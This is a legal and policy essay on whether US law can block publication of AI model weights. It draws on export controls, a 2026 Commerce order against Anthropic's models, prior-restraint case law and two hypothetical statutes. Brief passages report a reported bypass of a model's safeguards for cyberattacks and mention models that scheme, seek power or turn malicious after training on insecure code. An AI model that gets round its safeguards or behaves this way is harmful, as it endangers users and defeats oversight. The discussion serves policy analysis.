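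A company can shut off access to a model only if it has not published the weights. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality.

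Even a perfectly enforced American injunction against an American developer would not stop Chinese competitors such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot from publishing their weights. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese laboratories as "the global default" for open-weight AI. The Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress, and would lead more of the world to use Chinese models.

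The government could pursue the companies that host foreign models in the United States. Lawfare describes proposals to make these companies liable, as well as possible sanctions. It also describes an industry letter opposing broad restrictions, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others. In July, the White House preferred targeted bans on particular Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Pressure on hosts could make a model less convenient for law-abiding American businesses, but it would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy or rents computers abroad.

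The government's policy could also weaken its position in court. In August the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt from testing under its new safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework is voluntary, so the exemption does not amount to permitting a dangerous release. But a judge might still ask why an American publisher must withhold a capability that anyone can download from a foreign one.

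This objection is strongest when a foreign equivalent already exists and weaker when the American model is well ahead, because only its developer could then give the public that ability. Even then, the government would still have to admit that its order could only postpone the danger.

### Is a delay of a few months enough?

Warren thought a delay had value even if other countries would eventually get the hydrogen bomb. For model weights, the months before an equivalent open model appears are also valuable if people can use them to prepare. UK AISI makes this argument about cyberattacks, and calls the gap a "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

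Suppose that publishing a model would lead to 20 additional serious cyberattacks a month, and that a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model in five months. Keeping the weights secret until then prevents 100 attacks. If defenders do nothing in that time, attacks then begin at 20 a month and the delay has no further benefit. If defenders use the time to fix the flaws behind half of those attacks, only ten a month will follow, so the delay keeps preventing harm after it ends.

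Whether defenders would do this depends on who they are. A large software company may repair a flaw quickly, and the Firefox result suggests that even a few weeks can matter when attackers use a fix to attack users who have not yet installed it. A hospital with old equipment may be no better protected after five months than before. Preparing for a new biological threat could take much longer than the gap in the table.

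A delay can also keep useful tools from defenders. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit access to its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small group of partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI hoped for a wide release within weeks, but objected that this process kept the best tools from users, businesses and "cyber defenders". OpenAI had a commercial reason to complain, and the model was a hosted service rather than a published file. The objection still applies to weights, since defenders who cannot use the strongest closed models may depend on open ones.

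The existing powers had needed years to develop the hydrogen bomb, so Warren could at least imagine a delay of years. The likely delay for weights is shorter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months even if the United States paused development completely, which is far more drastic than a ban on publication.

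An exceptional power over publishers is hard to justify when its benefit is so short. If the same ability will be public in five months whatever the court does, this publication does not cause most of the later harm. The government can fairly reply that attacks during those five months would still do real harm, some of it irreversible. That reply is stronger for a model that could cause mass casualties than for one that would add to ordinary cybercrime.

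Court delays make the problem worse. The Progressive waited more than six months to publish and never got a ruling from the appeals court. If a dispute over weights took that long, an equivalent model could appear before the appeal ended, and the case might become moot, as The Progressive's did. The developer would have lost the whole period in which its model was new, and no higher court would have decided whether the restraint was lawful.

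A judge could reduce this risk by setting a short deadline and making the government prove again, when it arrived, that no comparable model was available. The Manhattan Institute proposes a voluntary timed delay. American laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation, and would get legal protection for cooperating on security in return. An order with a deadline would suit cyber risks best, because defenders can use the time to repair software. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might be just as dangerous when the order expired, and the government would probably ask the court to extend it.

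## How have other US controls on publishing technical information fared?

The U.S. government has also required people to get permission before disclosing some inventions, encryption software and files for making guns. Courts have rarely decided whether these controls are constitutional, because officials often changed the rule or settled the case before a higher court ruled on the First Amendment question. The appeals ruling most favorable to the government, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upheld an order against posting a program because of what the program could do. But *Corley* was a copyright case, and the order followed a full trial.

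In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two of Anthropic's AI models. The order concerned access to a service, and Anthropic had not published their weights. In November 2026 the department removed the only entry for model weights from its export control list. That entry had exempted published weights.

| Control | Trigger | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
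| Patent secrecy order | An opinion that disclosing an invention would harm national security | The head of a defense agency | Appeal to the secretary of commerce |
| Encryption export rules, 1996–1999 | Sending listed software abroad or posting it online | Commerce Department, with other agencies | Internal appeal, with almost no role for courts |
| Copyright law on decryption tools | Distributing a program that defeats copy protection | A judge, after someone sues | Trial and appeal |
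| Gun-file export rule, 2020 | Posting a file that a machine can use to make a gun | Commerce Department | Congress excluded most ordinary court review |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Exporting unpublished weights of the largest models | Commerce Department | Same as for gun files |
| Is-informed letter | A risk that officials see in one company's exports | Commerce Department | Same as for gun files |

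### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Patent Office must issue a secrecy order if, in the opinion of the head of a defense agency, disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that this test was looser than the one for ordinary classified documents, and that agency heads had delegated the decision far down the ranks. The Patent Office could do little more than try to dissuade an agency by pointing out that the invention was already in print.

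A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. There were 3,435 orders in force in June 1951 and 6,149 by the end of 1958. The number then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years, and by 2022 it was back to about 6,000.

Some patent secrecy orders stay in force after the technology they cover has been declassified. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because destroying the classified scrap would have cost about $650,000, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975.

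The Act entitles inventors to compensation, which Congress probably offered in exchange for keeping the system in peacetime. The committee called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight.

By 1980 no court had reviewed whether any secrecy order was appropriate, or tested the Act against the First Amendment, so the survival of thousands of orders is weak evidence that the Act is constitutional. Many of the inventors worked for military contractors, which could still sell the invention to the government and had little reason to sue. The committee thought the system was heavily weighted against private inventors, whom officials called "John Does".

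The Act would also be a poor model for a law on weights because it depends on the inventor applying for a patent. Someone who never applies can publish the invention. An AI company does not need a patent to release a model, so Congress would have to make companies submit their weights for review. The government could no longer argue that the inventor had asked it for a monopoly.

### Encryption software

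In 1978 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device that the computer scientist George Davida had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after he protested publicly. Over the next two decades, export rules became the government's main way of restricting encryption software. The State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, and at the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Under the Commerce rules, putting encryption software on an ordinary website counted as an export because foreigners could download it.

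The export rules did not apply to printed code. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included source code for encryption programs. Officials told him he could export the book without a license but would need one for a disk containing the same code. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district judge in Washington upheld the department's decision in *Karn v. United States Department of State*.

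The judge assumed that the code on the disk was speech. He held that the rule was content-neutral, because the government wanted to keep encryption products away from foreign intelligence targets and did not object to any idea in the code, and that it passed intermediate scrutiny. Karn pointed out that a foreigner could retype the code from the book, but the judge considered that a foreign policy question and would not second-guess the government. The appeals court never ruled on Karn's First Amendment claim. It sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules.

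The judge had a reasonable basis for treating disks differently from books, since a disk saves the user work. But that advantage was temporary, because in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of the code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software without breaking American law.

Daniel Bernstein did better in court. As a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining the method. The government told him he needed a license. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled for him 2–1 in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*.

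The panel held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could avoid that deadline by referring the application to the president. Applicants had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court.

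The *Bernstein* panel considered only source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and found that cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. It expressly declined to hold that all software is expressive, and it did not decide whether the rules were content-based. It also gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. Writers often overstate the ruling by citing it for the idea that computer code is speech.

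In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's narrow ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent even in California. In January 2000 the government changed the rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code after notifying officials. The larger group never ruled, and in 2003 the district judge dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

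*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent because the Sixth Circuit's opinion still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but needed a license for most of the programs. A district judge ruled against Junger on the grounds that encryption code was mainly functional.

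The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. But it did not strike down the export rules. It indicated that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny and consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest. Because the rules had just changed, it sent the case back for the district judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

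An AI developer could use *Junger* to argue that a file's practical function does not strip it of First Amendment protection, but would still have to show that researchers use weights to exchange ideas. Researchers do study and modify published weights, but nobody can read them the way a cryptographer reads Snuffle. *Bernstein* would help the developer even less, since weights resemble object code, which the panel left out of its ruling. Congress could avoid most of the faults the panel found by giving officials clear criteria and a firm deadline, and by letting developers go to court.

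The exemption for books would be little use for publishing weights. At 5,000 numbers a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 20 million pages, so a ban that covered only electronic files would still stop the model from circulating. But researchers would be free to explain in print how they had built it, and a court might count that in the government's favor.

### Code that speaks and functions

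In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others wrote DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption film studios use on DVDs so that people can copy the discs. Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, posted it on the magazine's website. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to distribute tools for defeating copy protection. After a trial, a judge in New York ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it.

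The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Corley*. It agreed that code can be speech, even if few people can read it, and suggested that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But it held that DeCSS also unlocks DVDs, and that this function is not speech. Since the law applied to DeCSS only because of its function, the court treated the order as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

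A government defending a ban on weights could likewise argue that it wants to stop computers from running a dangerous program and does not care what anyone learns by studying the file. This argument fits weights better than it fits Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article, which no computer could run. It fits less well if the danger is that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the "function" is then to give someone information.

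*Corley* also helps the government by suggesting that an injunction can be worthwhile even after the material has spread. The trial judge granted one although copies of DeCSS were already on many other websites. In 1979, by contrast, the government dropped its case against The Progressive after a single newspaper printed similar information. The comparison is limited because each person who copies a film does a little more harm to the studios, whereas a foreign weapons program needs only one copy of a secret.

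The judge in *Corley* held a trial with witnesses before issuing the permanent order, and applied a specific law to a program that everyone could test. The studios did not have to predict what a foreign government might do in ten years. An emergency order against an unreleased model, based partly on secret evidence, would be much more like the *Progressive* case. *Corley* also binds federal trial judges only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

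### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its gun files. People had already downloaded the best-known one, for a plastic pistol, roughly 100,000 times. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit left the restriction in place without deciding whether the files were speech, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

That summer the department settled, agreeing to let the organization publish the files and to pay some of its legal costs. A group of states immediately sued, and Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the settlement from taking effect. He thought the danger from untraceable guns outweighed the organization's loss, since Americans could still send each other the files by email or post. In 2019 he set aside the department's decision because officials had not given Congress the required notice or properly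 explained why they had changed their minds. That ruling concerned administrative procedure and left the First Amendment question open.

In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules normally exempt anything published, but the department requires a license to post online any file that is ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun or its main part. It does not require one for an article explaining how the gun works.

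The states sued again because they preferred the State Department's stricter rules. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them, two to one, because Congress had excluded this kind of decision from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A publisher could still argue that a license requirement violates the Constitution, but it could not argue under that Act that officials had ignored the evidence or failed to explain their decision, which was how the states had won in 2019.

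The gun-file rule is probably the closest existing model for a restriction on weights. It applies to publication itself, but covers only files that are ready to use, not explanations. A similar rule could cover weights that anyone can run to attack computer networks. The difficulty is that weights, unlike a gun file, have many uses.

### Published material and the AI Diffusion Rule

Section 734.7 of Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has "published", which means made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is enough, and the publisher does not have to ask first. Commerce has had to write exceptions to this exemption to cover gun files and some encryption software, which suggests that it would need another to stop people from publishing weights.

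The Biden administration decided not to ban the publication of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. The rule also created the first control on model weights, but only for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". *Dual-use* products have both civilian and military uses.

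According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computer operations, a threshold the bureau believed no model had yet reached. A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, and officials would have presumed refusal for most destinations. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on certain American chips.

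It did not cover published weights. A company could therefore have needed a license to send a file privately to one customer in India, but not to post the same file for anyone to download. This seems backwards as a way to keep a dangerous capability out of foreign hands, but it makes more sense as a way to stop rivals from quietly buying or stealing weights that American companies want to keep secret, while avoiding a First Amendment dispute over publication.

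The rule also exempted any closed model that had taken less computation to train than the largest published one. If the largest published model had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model that took 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would not have needed a license. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model's weights when those of a stronger model are free. But computation is only a rough measure of danger. A small model trained specifically on biology could be more dangerous than a huge general one and still fall below the threshold.

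No company ever had to comply with the control on weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of it, and told its officials not to enforce it. The control stayed in the regulations until the bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

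### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public in April because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) explains that selected organizations got Mythos 5 and the public got Fable 5, which had additional safeguards. An older model usually answered questions that Fable 5 was not allowed to answer.

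Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters take effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation, and the government does not publish them.

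This letter was far broader. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and Anthropic disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make "a cyber weapon" work. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

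Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research behind the dispute, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA, a think tank. Anthropic had given her the paper and asked for her opinion, so she was not fully independent, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check its account.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks the argument was really about when a capability deserves control. Anthropic wanted the government to consider what its models added to what people could already do. Officials seemed to think the capability itself justified control, even if others already had it. Hoefer sees merit in both views, and notes that a government cannot "un-export" a capability after it has spread. But he points out that the officials' approach could cover nearly every advanced model, and that it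 is much easier for an agency to apply because officials need not know what rival models can do.

The government soon retreated. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked for a few more days. By 1 July the government had reversed that decision too (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*), so the public was without Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

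Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order damaged foreign customers' trust in American AI. They point out that China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have been preparing the model long before the letter, so the order cannot be why GLM-5.2 exists, but it did give the company a good selling point.

The order worked because Anthropic had not published the weights. Forrest warns that action after a release may fail with an open-source model.

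### Did Commerce have the authority?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority cited in the letter. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

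Rozenshtein wrote three days after the letter, before Bloomberg published it. He thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order, but distinguished three things it might cover. The weights were "the cleanest fit", since they are the technology itself. Particular outputs might also count, because the EAR defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. He considered it "far from clear" that using a model over the internet was an export.

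*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after the letter became public, focuses on that last point. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed.

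The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to recovering source code from object code. An expert can sometimes do that, but the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of slow and difficult copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving access to a model one.

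Three official opinions support these doubts. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. A bill to extend the law to remote access was also pending in Congress, and it would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had the power to control such access.

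Section 744.22 has a different problem, because it applies to particular countries and the letter covered foreigners of any nationality, including Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both doubt that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export, and both think export controls probably cover access to the weights, so they disagree less than they seem to. The second point matters more for a ban on publication. If weights are technology under the EAR, Commerce could probably stop a company from sending them privately to a foreign buyer.

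Publication is treated differently because published material is exempt. The Harvard essay suggests that this exemption gave Anthropic "a plausible out". That seems doubtful, since Anthropic sold access to its models and never let the public copy them. A developer that had posted its weights for anyone to download would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

The president's separate power to impose economic sanctions would not easily fill the gap. It comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress amended to protect the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners. Those materials include books and films, but nobody knows whether a court would also include model weights. If it did, the government could not use the Act to stop an American from posting them.

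### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for drafting and managing lawsuits, challenged the order on 23 June 2026 in the federal court in Washington. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers working from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it.

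Legion argues that no export classification covers cloud access to a model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) also mentions the sanctions statute. Legion's claim that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials is the part of the case closest to the First Amendment.

No ruling in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* appears to have been reported. The government lifted the order about a week after Legion sued, which gave it a good argument that the case was moot. Legion could answer that a government cannot end a lawsuit just by withdrawing an order it might issue again. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion would probably have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, not merely that it had used them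 badly.

Even a complete victory for Legion would do little to settle whether weights can be published, because a court could hold that using a hosted model is not an export and still decide that sending the weights abroad is one.

The order may have affected other companies even without a court ruling. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the administration's system for reviewing new models as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer that has seen a competitor's product disappear within hours may agree to a request it has no legal duty to follow. A court would find such pressure harder to review than an order, because there may be no document to challenge.

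### The export rules of November 2026

The "new export controls" in the title of Graylin and Rosenwasser's Lawfare article were the June order on Anthropic. In late September, Khawam returned to the subject in Lawfare and argued that export controls could still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applied them at the right "chokepoints". *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, reported that some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

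The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule that followed, which was about chips, on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Chinese companies already could not buy many advanced American chips, but some rented time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides such companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a small amount by the standards of AI training.

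The rule does not restrict the publication or export of model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the control on weights from the export list. It could still affect open-weight models indirectly, because a Chinese developer that cannot rent enough chips may take longer to train its next model and so publish it later.

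This way of slowing the spread of open models avoids most First Amendment problems, because renting out a computer is not speech in the way that publishing a file may be. But its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and had supported the same bill on remote access, which Congress still had not passed.

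Commerce could still try to stop an American company from publishing a particular model by sending it an is-informed letter before the release. Such a letter can cover only items subject to the EAR. The company would reply that posting the weights on a public website makes them published, which takes them outside the regulations. Unless Commerce first wrote an exception like the one for gun files, that would be a strong defense, and the company might win without a court deciding whether weights are speech.

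## Could a similar statute for dangerous model weights survive?

If publishing weights counts as speech, courts would probably strike down a law that made every large model's weights secret from creation. A law that let an agency test a model and then ask a judge to block its release would be much more likely to survive, but the judge might demand more proof of harm than a test can provide. Congress has passed neither kind of law. In 2026 members of both parties proposed federal powers over dangerous models, and the White House set up a voluntary review.

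Two hypothetical statutes help show what a court would object to. Statute A copies the Atomic Energy Act. Under it, the weights of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations are secret from creation until the government releases them, no matter who trained the model. Publishing them is a crime, and the government can also ask for an injunction.

Statute B requires a developer to give an agency a copy of an advanced model 30 days before publishing its weights. The agency tests the model for capabilities listed in the law, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help, or guiding a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If the model has one of them, the agency can designate it as dangerous. To block publication, the agency must also sue before the 30 days are up and persuade a judge. Otherwise, the developer can publish.

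### Is publishing weights speech?

If a court decided that publishing weights was not speech, it would ask only whether the law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and both statutes would easily pass that test.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. In their view, the Ninth Circuit protected Daniel Bernstein's encryption program because cryptographers used it to communicate, not because all software is speech. They compare an AI model to a skyscraper. Architects and engineers exchange ideas through its plans, but the government can still regulate its fire exits. Engineers read and discuss the code that trains and runs a model, so they expect courts to protect that code. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, so they class weights with object code. Their claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code goes too far, because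 the panel left that question open.

Their paper is tentative. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a summary of the project, Mark (2025) calls the paper "a starting point for future work" and notes that the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise. But Rozenshtein, a law professor, also concludes that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

An older case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), supports them. A company sold software that generated instructions for buying and selling currency futures, and advised customers to follow them without second-guessing. The Second Circuit held that these instructions, though expressed in words, were not protected speech because customers were meant to follow them mechanically. A computer running weights that direct an attack on a network follows them at least as mechanically.

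People who want First Amendment protection for weights usually start with a model's output. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and on the right to editorial control, which he thinks covers a company's choices about training data, objectives and guardrails. An essay in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as "pure speech", so that laws about them would have to pass strict scrutiny.

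The right to receive information is the stronger of Barthold's two arguments. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Chatbot users could make a similar claim. Barthold's other argument, about editorial control, cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Barrett wrote separately that the answer might be different if a company left those choices to an AI tool.

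Courts have barely considered whether the First Amendment protects what models write. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, recalls that the first judge to face the issue was "not prepared" early in the case to call a language model's output speech, and the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected.

Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs don't deserve full First Amendment protection, because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through them. He thinks they deserve a lesser protection, like that given to loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak or listen. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar position. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so it is hard to call the answer OpenAI's opinion. But the essay does not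 claim that AI systems fall entirely outside the First Amendment.

Even if a model's outputs are speech, its weights may not be, just as a printing press is not speech. But the government cannot escape the First Amendment just by targeting the equipment used to produce speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The best argument for protecting weights is that people need them to create, study and receive speech. Courts would probably give weights some protection on that basis, though less than they give an article. A judge could also avoid deciding whether weights are speech by assuming that they are and asking whether the law is constitutional anyway, much as the Supreme Court did with the TikTok ban.

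### Is the law content-based?

Statute A looks better than Statute B on this point. The number of operations used in training is unrelated to any topic or opinion, so a court might call the rule content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. But when a developer asks the government to release its weights, officials would have to look at what the model can do or say, and Statute A gives them no criteria for deciding. They could release a friendly company's weights and delay a critic's request for years.

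Statute B explicitly depends on what a model can do. A rule about models that can break into networks fits the idea of a content-neutral law fairly well, because the software would do the same damage even if no human read its output. But a court following *Reed* would probably treat a rule about models that can explain how to make a virus as content-based, because the danger comes from a person reading and understanding the answer.

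Mark and Scher expect this split. They think a licensing scheme would need to filter text about biological weapons, and that this requirement would face strict scrutiny. They also think the government could win, partly because the Supreme Court in *Holder* let the government restrict speech without proof of an imminent attack. Congress would be wise to put the cyber and biological rules in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force.

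### Does the prior-restraint standard apply?

Both statutes delay publication, so both raise the issue of prior restraint. Courts have allowed some systems that require permission to speak, and *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the most important case on how such systems must work.

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. Under the state's law, if the board banned a film, the exhibitor had to go to court to have the ban lifted, and the judges had no deadline for ruling. In the only reported example, the first ruling took four months and the final one six.

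The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction and allowed film licensing only with safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. Any restraint before the ruling must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation. The justices mentioned a possible model, a New York procedure for obscene books that provided a hearing within a day and a decision within two days of the hearing. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot use a license to reward or punish particular speakers.

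Mark and Scher list four safeguards for AI licensing: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Statute A has a clear rule about which weights are secret but none of the four safeguards for decisions about releasing them. It would probably fail even under the looser test for content-neutral permits, which the government might invoke. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about rallies in a public park, the Supreme Court held that such permits need fewer safeguards but still required standards that could guide officials and let judges review their decisions.

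Statute B has the safeguards, but 30 days may be too long. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court saved a law on importing obscene material by reading two deadlines into it. Customs officials had to start court proceedings within 14 days of seizing something, and the trial court had to decide the case within 60 days after proceedings began. The agency under Statute B has a fair reason to take longer, because testing a model is harder than looking at a photograph. A developer could also submit an early version while still training the model. Statute B also needs a deadline for the judge, because the court could still be slow after a prompt agency review, as The Progressive found.

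Good procedure is not enough if weights are protected speech. The Maryland censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. For protected speech, the judge must also decide how much danger justifies blocking publication, and Congress cannot lower that constitutional standard by statute.

Suppose the agency proves that a model can break into a small company's network in six attempts out of ten. That could well be enough to block the release under intermediate scrutiny. Under the Stewart test, the agency would have to show that the release would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. Criminals would almost certainly use the model, but damage to small businesses might not be serious enough. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might threaten serious enough damage, but nobody could say that it would surely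 cause one. The agency would therefore lose many cases under Statute B if judges applied the Stewart test literally, and this is the most likely way for the statute to fail.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing. They argue that safety tests target a model's dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or scheming, and compare this favorably with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The difference is real, but they also report that language models trained to write insecure computer code sometimes became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Training required for safety could likewise change what a model says on other subjects. Statute B reduces this risk because it sets no training requirements, although a developer that fears a lawsuit may retrain its model anyway.

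### Is the law narrowly tailored?

Statute A is a poor fit because training computation is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose developers plan to publish 50 models in a year, and five are dangerous. Twenty of the 50 are above the statute's computation threshold, including two of the dangerous ones. Statute A would block publication of all 20, although 18 are harmless, and it would miss the three dangerous models below the threshold.

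Suppose the agency under Statute B tests all 50 models, catches four of the five dangerous ones, and wrongly flags three of the 45 harmless ones. It would sue over seven models, and the judge might allow publication of some of the three harmless ones. This is a much closer fit, but even a university with a small model would have to wait for a test. If Congress limited testing to the largest models to spare small developers, the agency would miss the same three dangerous models that Statute A misses.

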